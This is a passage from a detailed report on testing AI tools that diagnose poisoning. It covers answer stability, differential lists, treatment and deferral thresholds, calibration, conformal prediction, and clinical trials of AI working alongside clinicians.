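Training models to reason before they answer may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, with reasoning mode on and off. The study measured pairwise agreement among the wrong answers only, meaning the share of pairs that match. If a tool gives four wrong answers about one patient, three "opioid" and one "sedative", three of the six pairs match, so the agreement is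 0.5.

This agreement was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on difficult science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A hospital would normally prefer the reasoning version because it makes fewer mistakes, but can expect that asking the same question repeatedly will reveal fewer of the mistakes that remain. Whether this applies to medical diagnosis is untested.

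### Why stability is still worth having

An unstable tool is harder to validate. Evaluators can estimate the average error rate of a tool that answers partly at random if they run enough cases. But they cannot predict which answer a particular patient will get, and if moving to a new server changes the answers, their results may no longer apply to the tool in use. Harada similarly argues that reproducible answers leave less uncertainty about how a model behaves. A repeatable mistake is also easier to investigate and correct.

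Fairness is another argument for stable answers, because similar patients should get similar advice. If two farm workers arrive an hour apart with the same signs and the tool suggests atropine for only one of them, nobody can give the other a medical reason for the difference.

However, stable advice can still be bad, and stability can concentrate the harm on one group. Suppose a tool misses 20 of every 100 insecticide poisonings. If the misses are random, every patient has a 20% risk of being missed, and a second run would catch most of the missed cases. If the tool always misses the 20 patients whose skin is dry, the total is the same, but a second run would miss them again.

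A hospital that sets the temperature to zero also hides variation that might have warned of an error. It could instead run the tool many times at a higher temperature and show the physician a summary, such as "opioid in 80% of runs, cholinergic in 20%". The summary would vary less between uses than a single answer would. With ten runs, the 80% figure would typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and with 50 runs by about six. DeToxR takes about nine seconds per patient, so a hospital with enough computers could finish the runs in time by doing them in parallel.

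The physician would have to know that the percentages show how often the model gives each answer, which can differ greatly from the chance that the patient took that poison.

### One answer or the same list of possibilities

When experts disagree about a case, a single diagnosis leaves out a possibility the physician needs to consider. Suppose three toxicologists would diagnose opioid poisoning and two would diagnose cholinergic poisoning, which insecticides can cause. If a tool always answers "opioid", the physician won't learn from it that insecticide is possible. If its answer alternates between the two, the physician will learn this only by asking more than once. It would be better for every run to return the same short list, such as "opioid most likely, insecticide possible, check for sweat and saliva". The physician could then give naloxone, look for those signs and have atropine ready.

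Most stability scores do not suit answers of this kind. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a system that asks a model for several lists of possible diagnoses. It pools all the diagnoses, calculates the entropy and flags the case for review if the result is too high. Pooling mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, as two imaginary tools show:

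| Ten runs on one patient | Pooled entropy | Average entropy within a run | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run lists opioid and cholinergic as equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five runs list only opioid, five list only cholinergic | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the runs give percentages, the pooled entropy is the sum of the other two columns. The first tool is perfectly stable about an uncertain patient, while the second tool's answers change between runs even though each one looks certain. It is reasonable to flag both patients, since both may need a specialist's attention. But an evaluator who saw only the pooled figure could not tell that the first tool's output is stable.

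#### Whether models can produce a good list

Current models seem to be better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities at the start of a case. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases, from the first list of possible diagnoses to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but failure rates on the first list were often above 80%.

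That failure rate exaggerates how poorly the models did, because a model failed a question if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time. With partial credit, the models still scored about 21 percentage points lower on the first list than on the final diagnosis. The models also ran with optional reasoning settings off, so they could probably have done better.

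Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate alone cannot show this, because a model that listed too many possibilities would also fail. In an emergency, a patient could miss out on an antidote if the list omits insecticide, but a physician with minutes to act would get little help from a list of twelve poisons.

Each model's average scores varied little across three runs of the cases, although the individual lists may have changed. This is another example of stable performance on a task that models do poorly.

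#### How to test the list

A list of possible diagnoses, like a single diagnosis, can be stable without reflecting the individual patient. A tool could return "opioid 60%, sedative 30%, cholinergic 10%" for every drowsy patient, and those figures might match the hospital's usual mix of poisonings. Lists should therefore also be tested by making meaningful changes to the record. If wet skin and a slow heart rate are added, the percentages should change.

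If the estimated chance of an opioid falls from 60% to 55% between two runs, treatment does not change. But if insecticide disappears from the list of possible causes, the physician may never look for the signs that would call for atropine.

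## Deciding which cases the tool may answer and which go to a specialist

A list such as "opioid 60%, sedative 30%, cholinergic 10%" helps a physician only if they know how likely a diagnosis must be to justify treatment. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The same harms determine when a hospital should withhold the tool's answer and send the case to a specialist (deferral).

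### When a probability justifies an antidote

Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of having a particular poisoning. Let $B$ be the net benefit of the antidote to a patient who has that poisoning, and $H$ the net harm to a patient who does not. Treating everyone with the same signs gains $B$ for a share $p$ of them and costs $H$ for the rest, so treatment is better on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H$$

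Rearranging gives the treatment threshold:

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit this result to Pauker and Kassirer and write it in the equivalent form $1/(1+B/H)$, which depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. The ratios below are invented, but they illustrate how much two antidotes can differ.

| Treatment | Assumed ratio | Threshold |
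|---|---|---|
| Naloxone for a patient who is barely breathing | Benefit is 50 times the harm | 1/51, or about 2% |
| Flumazenil when other drugs may be involved | Harm is nine times the benefit | 9/10, or 90% |

If a tool gives an 80% chance that a patient took a sedative and a 20% chance that they took an opioid, the physician should give naloxone, the antidote for the opioid, even though the opioid is less likely, and hold back flumazenil.

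Naloxone's harms are usually small. The American Heart Association describes major complications as rare and dose-related. *Fact vs. fiction*, a review of naloxone, cites a study of 1,831 treated patients in which 1.1% developed fluid in the lungs, though the overdose itself may have caused some of these cases. Large doses can also put a dependent patient into withdrawal. *Naloxone dosing in the era of synthetic opioids* cites a comparison in which patients given 8 mg through the nose had 2.5 times the risk of withdrawal symptoms of those given 4 mg, but survival did not differ significantly. A physician can keep $H$ low by starting with a small dose.

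The benefit of naloxone depends on what else the staff can do. Assisted breathing may keep the patient alive, and the American Heart Association found no study that compared naloxone with breathing support alone. But even if the benefit were only five times the harm, the threshold would be 17%.

Flumazenil is riskier. *Adverse Events Associated with Flumazenil Treatment* (Penninga, Graudal and colleagues, 2016) combined 13 trials in patients with a known or suspected benzodiazepine overdose. Serious events, most often seizures and abnormal heart rhythms, affected 12 of 498 patients given flumazenil and two of 492 given a placebo. That is about one extra serious event for every 50 patients treated. Nobody died during the blinded part of the trials.

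More recent evidence suggests a lower risk. *Prehospital Flumazenil* (Hanson, Beaver and colleagues, 2026) reports no adverse events in 69 patients treated by ambulance crews in Kansas, some of whom had taken several drugs. But if the true rate of serious events were 2.4%, as in the trials, a group of 69 patients would still have none about 19% of the time. The crews' records also rarely covered what happened after handover. BestBETs' *Is the use of flumazenil in suspected benzodiazepine overdose* found seizures in 20 of 2,029 suspected overdoses (about 1%).

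The danger of giving flumazenil probably lies mostly in mixed overdoses. According to *Flumazenil reversal of remimazolam-induced sedation*, an early analysis of seizures after flumazenil found cyclic antidepressants, which can cause seizures themselves, in 42% of cases. A tool that returns "sedative 95%" gives the physician the probability that the patient took a benzodiazepine, but the physician also needs the probability that the patient took something else that flumazenil would make more dangerous.

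The formula assumes that no further test is available before treatment. In poisoning, most laboratory tests are unavailable then, but a clinician can still re-examine the patient's skin and mouth. The formula also assumes that $p$ is the real chance of the poisoning, and a tool's percentage may differ from it.

### How a deferral rule works

Under the simplest deferral rule, the software shows its answer if its confidence score is above a cut-off and otherwise sends the case to a specialist.

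The cut-off should depend on costs, like the treatment threshold. Let $s$ be the chance that the tool's answer is right, $L$ the harm from a wrong diagnosis, $D$ the cost of the delay and the specialist's time, and $q$ the chance that the specialist is wrong. Using the tool's answer costs $(1-s)L$ on average, and deferring costs $D + qL$. Deferring is better when

$$1-s > q + \frac{D}{L}$$

If a wrong diagnosis does 50 times as much harm as the delay from a referral, and the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, the hospital should defer to the specialist whenever the tool's confidence is below 93%. If the specialist is wrong 30% of the time on such cases, the cut-off falls to 68%. The calculation leaves out how physicians react when the tool withholds an answer, which only tests with clinicians can measure.

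A stricter cut-off should reduce the tool's errors, but it sends more cases to specialists. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines the two usual measures: coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off, and risk should fall as the model answers fewer questions.

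*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives real figures, although the model's task was to draw conclusions from evidence and not to diagnose patients:

| Answers accepted | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| The most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| The most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

Deferring a fifth of the answers removed 64 of the 89 errors, so this score was good at finding mistakes. The last row shows no errors in 427 answers, but by the rule of three, that is still compatible with an error rate as high as 0.7%. The true limit is higher if someone picks the cut-off after seeing where the errors stop.

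Deciding which cases the tool may answer requires a score that separates correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Variation between runs is one possible score, but it misses errors that a model repeats. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues tested a score based on how predictable the text of a diagnosis is to a language model that has just processed the case. Across 392 published cases, a correct diagnosis scored better than an incorrect one only 67% of the time. The correct diagnosis usually scored better than the average wrong one on the same list, but not reliably better than the strongest wrong one, which is the comparison a physician needs.

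Developers can also let a language model decline to answer, but how often it does so can depend on the prompt. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a test of medical questions, Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of questions when the prompt had no worked examples and on 1.3% when it had some. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a model will abstain when they would. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared how models and physicians marked answers to clinical questions. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the two models whose marks were closest to theirs never abstained.

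A tool could also request more information about the patient before handing the case to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats these as separate actions. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation between clinician and patient and decides after each turn whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. Checking whether the man with the damp shirt and slow heart is drooling takes seconds, and calling a poison centre takes minutes.

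### Calibration

A physician can compare a tool's percentage with a treatment threshold only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that its answers are right about as often as its stated confidence implies. To check this, evaluators group past answers by confidence and count how many were right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 0 points |
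| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3 \text{ points}$$

A tool with a gap of only three points can still be badly overconfident about some kinds of patient, even in the 95% group, where confidence matches accuracy overall. Suppose that 40 of that group's 600 patients worked on farms, and that the tool was right about 24 of them (60%) and about 546 of the other 560 (97.5%). Overall accuracy is still exactly 95%, but a farm worker whose answer comes with 95% confidence has a 40% chance of a wrong diagnosis. Evaluators would find this only if they checked farm workers separately.

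Correcting a tool's confidence scores can make them more accurate without improving the choice of which cases go to a specialist. If the scores are always ten points too high, the developers can subtract ten points, which makes them usable for treatment decisions. The order of the patients stays the same, so a hospital that defers the 30% of patients with the lowest scores will defer the same people as before. Good deferral requires wrong answers to have lower scores than right ones, and an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order cannot achieve this.

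*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that deferring the cases a model is least certain about can make its results on the remaining cases worse. The study tested models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The main model, which combined patient records with chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.739 on all patients. With the least certain cases deferred, the AUC should have risen, but it averaged 0.705 over the range of cut-offs. The expected calibration error was only about two points, so it did not reveal the problem. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUC with deferral to 0.764 but more than doubled the calibration error.

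They attribute the problem to overconfidence, especially about rare conditions. Some of this overconfidence may be unavoidable, because they measured calibration separately among patients who had each condition. Suppose insecticide causes 3% of poisonings and nothing in a patient's record suggests it. A perfectly calibrated tool would be 97% confident that each patient had not been exposed, and would be right 97% of the time, but it would be confidently wrong about every patient who had been exposed. A lower AUC also does not prove that more of the remaining answers were wrong, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. Even so, the result suggests that a confidence cut-off can't be relied on to catch rare poisonings, since good calibration alone doesn't make a tool uncertain about them.

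### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. The skin classifier that Stutz and colleagues calibrated used it. For a poisoning tool and a 90% guarantee, it could work like this:

1. Train the tool, then take 99 other patients whose poison is known.
2. Give each of the 99 a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the tool assigned to the right class. A high score means a bad miss.
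3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every class whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 15%.

If a patient has a 97% probability of opioid poisoning, the list contains only opioids. If the probabilities are 50% for an opioid, 30% for a sedative and 20% for a cholinergic poison, the list contains all three.

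The guarantee holds because, if the new patient is drawn from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the right class. With $n$ patients and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The tool does not have to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor one will produce long lists. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains that the only assumption is exchangeability, which means roughly that the order in which the old and new patients arrived carries no information.

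Letting the tool answer whenever its list has one entry, and sending all other cases to a specialist, doesn't ensure that 90% of its answers are right, because the 90% applies to all lists together. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients get longer lists that always include the right poison, and 600 get a single answer that is right for 500 of them. The lists include the right poison for 900 patients, or 90%, but the single answers are right only 83% of the time.

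*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that the guarantee can also fail for particular groups. Lists could always omit a rare class, such as cholinergic poisoning, and still meet the 90% target overall. Evaluators can set a separate cut-off for each class, but a 99% guarantee for cholinergic poisoning requires at least 99 confirmed cases. Methods that protect smaller groups also tend to produce longer lists.

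The guarantee can fail when the patient population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on a different set of patients. The lists should have included the correct answer for 90% of them but did so for only 22% to 25%. One model gave a single answer for every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19, found coverage of 84% to nearly 100% in validation and 12% to 100% later.

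A sudden fall in coverage is at least a clear warning that the tool no longer suits its patients, but a hospital will notice the fall only if it finds out what its patients had taken. When a new drug starts to circulate, the lists may stop being reliable weeks before any laboratory result shows it.

### Why the gate matters as much as the model

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 poisoned patients, of whom 700 are simple cases and 300 are hard. The tool is meant to answer the simple cases, with a 1% error rate, and a rule called the gate decides which cases those are.

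The tool makes seven errors on the 700 simple cases. The gate defers 285 of the 300 hard cases to a specialist but classifies the other 15 as simple. The tool gets half of those wrong on average, which adds 7.5 errors. A gate that catches 95% of hard cases still lets through slightly more errors than the tool makes on all the simple cases.

In general, with $N_s$ simple and $N_h$ hard cases, error rates $e_s$ and $e_h$, and a share $m$ of hard cases that get past the gate,

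$$\text{errors} = N_s e_s + N_h\, m\, e_h$$

| Version | Errors on simple cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Tool makes half as many errors on simple cases | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Half as many hard cases get past the gate | 7 | 3.75 | 10.75 |
| Twice as many hard cases get past the gate | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| No gate | 7 | 150 | 157 |

Improving the gate that decides which cases go to a specialist is worth about as much as improving the model. Developers report the model's accuracy far more often than they report how many hard cases the gate lets the tool answer. By the rule of three, if a gate sends all of about 60 hard cases to a specialist, evaluators can be 95% confident that it lets through no more than 5% of such cases.

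A stricter gate takes more of specialists' time. If a higher cut-off let through only five hard cases but also deferred 200 simple ones, the tool's errors would fall from 14.5 to 7.5, and calls to specialists would rise from 285 to 495.

The example also makes deferral look better than it is, because specialists make mistakes too. If toxicologists were wrong about 30% of hard cases, they would have misdiagnosed 4.5 of the 15 that got past the gate, so failing to defer those cases adds only three errors. They would also misdiagnose about 85 of the 285 deferred patients. The hospital could then truthfully report a 2% error rate for the tool while misdiagnosing about 100 of its 1,000 patients.

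However, the 15 cases are unlikely to be typical hard cases. They got past the gate because they looked simple, like an insecticide poisoning that resembles an opioid overdose. The tool may be wrong about more than half of them, and errors of this kind can leave a patient without the antidote they need.

### Systems that already divide the work

#### CoDoC

CoDoC, published in its final form in 2023, was an early attempt to learn the gate from data. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a small program that sits on top of a finished diagnostic model. For each past case, the program needs the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates, for every score, whether the model or the clinicians are more likely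 to be right, and it defers to the clinicians where they are. This estimate is the $q$ in the deferral formula.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, whose diagnoses came from biopsies and 39 months of follow-up. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. CoDoC deferred some cases to this process and decided the rest without a radiologist. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and clinicians had 66% less work, while the rate of cancer detection stayed about the same. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities imply about 20%.

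In further tests with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives for three. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly, presumably because their scores did not separate the cases where clinicians did better from the rest. All these tests used old records, so the results rest on the assumption that a radiologist who receives a deferred case would make the same diagnosis as before.

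#### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to divide work between AI and radiologists during actual screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

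Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are the best available count of the gate's mistakes. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below the trial's preset limit of 1.20, so the trial shows that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive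 breast cancers* (2026), showed that AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%.

This is much stronger evidence than any poisoning study offers, but it is for a less ambitious arrangement, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas, and the marking may account for much of the higher sensitivity.

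#### Normal chest X-rays

Some systems go further and report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, with a combined sensitivity of 97.8%. The counts for three of them show that a gate's safety depends on how evaluators measure it:

| Study | X-rays released as normal | Abnormal X-rays among them | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
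|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in Russia | 315,491 | 290 (0.09%) | 0.1% |
| General population in India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 (0.1%) | 33% |
| Hospitals in Denmark | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 0.9% |

The Russian and Indian systems had almost the same error rate among the X-rays they released, but the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Its error rate stayed low because abnormal X-rays were very rare. The Danish system missed fewer than 1 in 100 abnormal X-rays, but 1 in 13 of the X-rays it released was abnormal because most patients in that study were ill. An emergency department is more like the Danish hospitals than like a screening programme.

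These counts may be inaccurate because Vasilev and colleagues calculated most of them from published percentages. The Russian figures, from a study that Vasilev also led, appear to count every X-ray that the AI held back as abnormal. That would make 45% of the screening X-rays abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. If the true figure was 10%, the system missed about 0.5% of abnormal X-rays, not 0.1%. The review's conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical practice seems premature, because only one large study took place under real conditions.

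High sensitivity also limits how much work the tool saves. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites systems with a sensitivity above 99% that cleared only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays. In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, AI could identify half of the normal X-rays, which would have cut the reporting work by 15%.

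Nash and colleagues also note that radiologists have no agreed definition of "normal". An old scar may count as abnormal in one study and normal in another. British rules currently require a person to sign off each report, although Oxipit's system has European approval to report normal X-rays by itself. If hospitals remove radiologists from this work, nobody will routinely notice the AI's errors, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays it has cleared.

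### What poisoning lacks

Each of these systems depends on conditions that the physician on the night shift does not have.

| | Breast screening | Normal chest X-rays | Poisoning at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days | Usually hours or days | Minutes |
| Who takes a deferred case | Radiologists | A radiologist | The same physician, with a poison centre on the phone |
| How errors come to light | Biopsies and years of follow-up | Re-reading stored images | Often they don't |

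The most important difference is time, because a deferred mammogram can wait for a second reader but a man breathing six times a minute can't. When the tool defers a poisoning case, it therefore has to give instructions for the meantime. Even without settling on a diagnosis, it could prompt the physician to support breathing, give a small dose of naloxone if the chance of an opioid is above a few percent, check for sweat and saliva, and measure paracetamol.

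A toxicologist consulted by phone also has less to work with than a radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram. The radiologist can independently study the same image the AI saw, while the toxicologist has only the physician's description. If the physician has overlooked the patient's wet skin, the toxicologist may make the same mistake as the tool. Hospitals could reduce this risk with fixed rules that defer a case regardless of the tool's confidence, for example when nobody has recorded the patient's skin or pupils, when the heart is unexpectedly slow, or when the history mentions pesticides.

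The gate is hard to build and check because poisoned patients often recover without anyone learning what they took. CoDoC's developers, by contrast, had 60,755 cases for building and tuning it, including 1,198 with cancer confirmed by biopsy. To check the gate, a hospital could store blood from a random tenth of the patients whose cases the tool answered. A laboratory would analyse the blood later, and toxicologists would judge whether the drugs it found explain the patients' signs. In the example with 1,000 patients, the tool answered 715 cases and made 14.5 errors, so this audit would find one or two of them. Many hospitals would have to combine their results to learn whether the gate was working.

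## Testing clinicians and the tool together

Even with a good gate, a poisoned patient's treatment depends on what the physician does with the tool's answer. The physician may ignore a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one, so evaluators have to test the physician and the tool together.

### Why an accurate tool may not help

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. Doctors gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

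The accuracy of the physician and tool together depends on three numbers:

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a f + (1-a)\,r$$

Here $a$ is the tool's accuracy, $f$ is the share of cases the physician gets right when the tool is right, and $r$ is the share the physician gets right when the tool is wrong. A test of the tool alone measures only $a$.

Suppose physicians reject 2% of the correct answers from either of two diagnostic tools. Suppose also that they catch 60% of the errors from a tool that is 90% accurate, because they have learned to check it, but only 10% of the errors from a tool that is 95% accurate, because they trust it more.

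| For every 1,000 patients | 90% accurate tool | 95% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the tool | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the physician fails to correct | 40 | 45 |
| Right answers the physician rejects | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 58 | 64 |

These figures are invented, but they show how a hospital could buy the more accurate tool and end up with more misdiagnosed patients.

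### Four stages of testing

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed testing medical AI in phases, much as companies test drugs. For a poisoning tool, the order could be:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The tool diagnoses past patients from their records | Accuracy and stability on known cases | Whether the tool works with live data |
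| Silent trial | The tool runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its output | Accuracy on today's patients, speed, technical faults | What physicians do with the answers |
| Small supervised use | A few physicians use the tool under close watch | Whether they use it, and any common hazards | Rare harms, small benefits |
| Randomised or stepped comparison | Chance decides who gets the tool, or when | The effect on treatment and patients | Very rare harms, the effect of later versions |

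#### Retrospective tests

The published tests of Tak, ToxNet and DeToxR all belong to the first stage. This stage is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but old records include things physicians did because they already suspected the diagnosis. *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had learned to use antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it sometimes gave no warning until a physician had already ordered antibiotics.

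A tool for diagnosing poisoning could learn that patients who received naloxone had taken opioids. It would do well on old records but be useless before treatment. Evaluators can prevent this by giving the tool only what staff recorded before giving the first antidote.

Many tools are never tested on anything but past records. Glauser interviewed an emergency physician who had used past records to test a tool that detects blood clots in the lung. Her team had not found a hospital willing to do the technical work needed to try it on live data.

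#### Silent trials

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of a failure this stage can catch. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection. In the silent trial, its AUC on 523 new kidney images was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as blocked.

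The new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, but adding age and affected side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC was 0.92.

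The fault didn't worsen any child's care, because the clinicians never saw the predictions. A poisoning tool might have a similar fault if hospital software fills in "normal" when nobody has examined the pupils. Measuring the tool's average accuracy on old records might not reveal the fault.

Silent trials are often less thorough than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUC, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians later established about the patient. Adelaide University's announcement of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), adds that no formal guidelines exist for these trials. For a poisoning tool, a silent trial without stored blood samples and toxicologists to interpret them would mostly measure how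 often the tool agreed with the treating physician.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial also can't show whether a tool saves time or changes decisions. When clinical signs have to be typed into the tool, a research nurse with time to check the patient's skin may enter better information than a physician who is also trying to keep the patient breathing.

#### Small supervised use

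*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in an Israeli emergency department. Yesil (2026) reports the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The four-week study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

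The small sample limits what the safety result can show. If half of the patients were in the unit with the tool and doctors opened it for half of those, they used it for about 280 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate of adverse events could still be about 1%.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but the p-value was 0.077, which implies a 95% interval from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer. In July, the developers had claimed that the tool cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). The pilot gives little support for savings that large, although the two sources may have measured waiting differently.

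The most useful finding is that doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each extra hour on shift also cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for two in three patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in eight after eight hours. Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue, but fatigue within a shift can't explain a fall from week to week unless shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off. Either way, a tool meant for a physician working alone at four in the morning has to be tested under those conditions.

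#### Randomised and stepped comparisons

Patients in an emergency department can be hard to randomise one by one, because a physician who learns something from the tool with one patient will remember it with the next. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals. In a stepped comparison, all the hospitals start without the tool and switch it on one after another in random order. Researchers compare each hospital's results with its own earlier ones, and use the hospitals still waiting for the tool to account for changes in season or in the drug supply.

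A plain before-and-after study lacks that second comparison. Taylor and colleagues (2025) used this design to evaluate a tool that suggests an urgency level to triage nurses, in three emergency departments of one health system. They reported that patients moved through the departments faster after nurses began using the tool. This is some of the better evidence of benefit because it comes from routine care. But staffing and the mix of patients could also have changed, and patients can move through faster without their care becoming more accurate.

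Randomised trials can still be biased or too small. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI-assisted tools. About 77% favoured the tool, but only about 21% had a low overall risk of bias, and small samples limited most of the trials.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a wrong answer from a machine, or to stop looking once they have the machine's answer. Researchers usually study it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice, which they could not do with real patients.

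In one of the best-known experiments, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose written cases of breathing failure with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. By those figures, clinicians would be more accurate without AI if its advice were biased in more than about one case in five.

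Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

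| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
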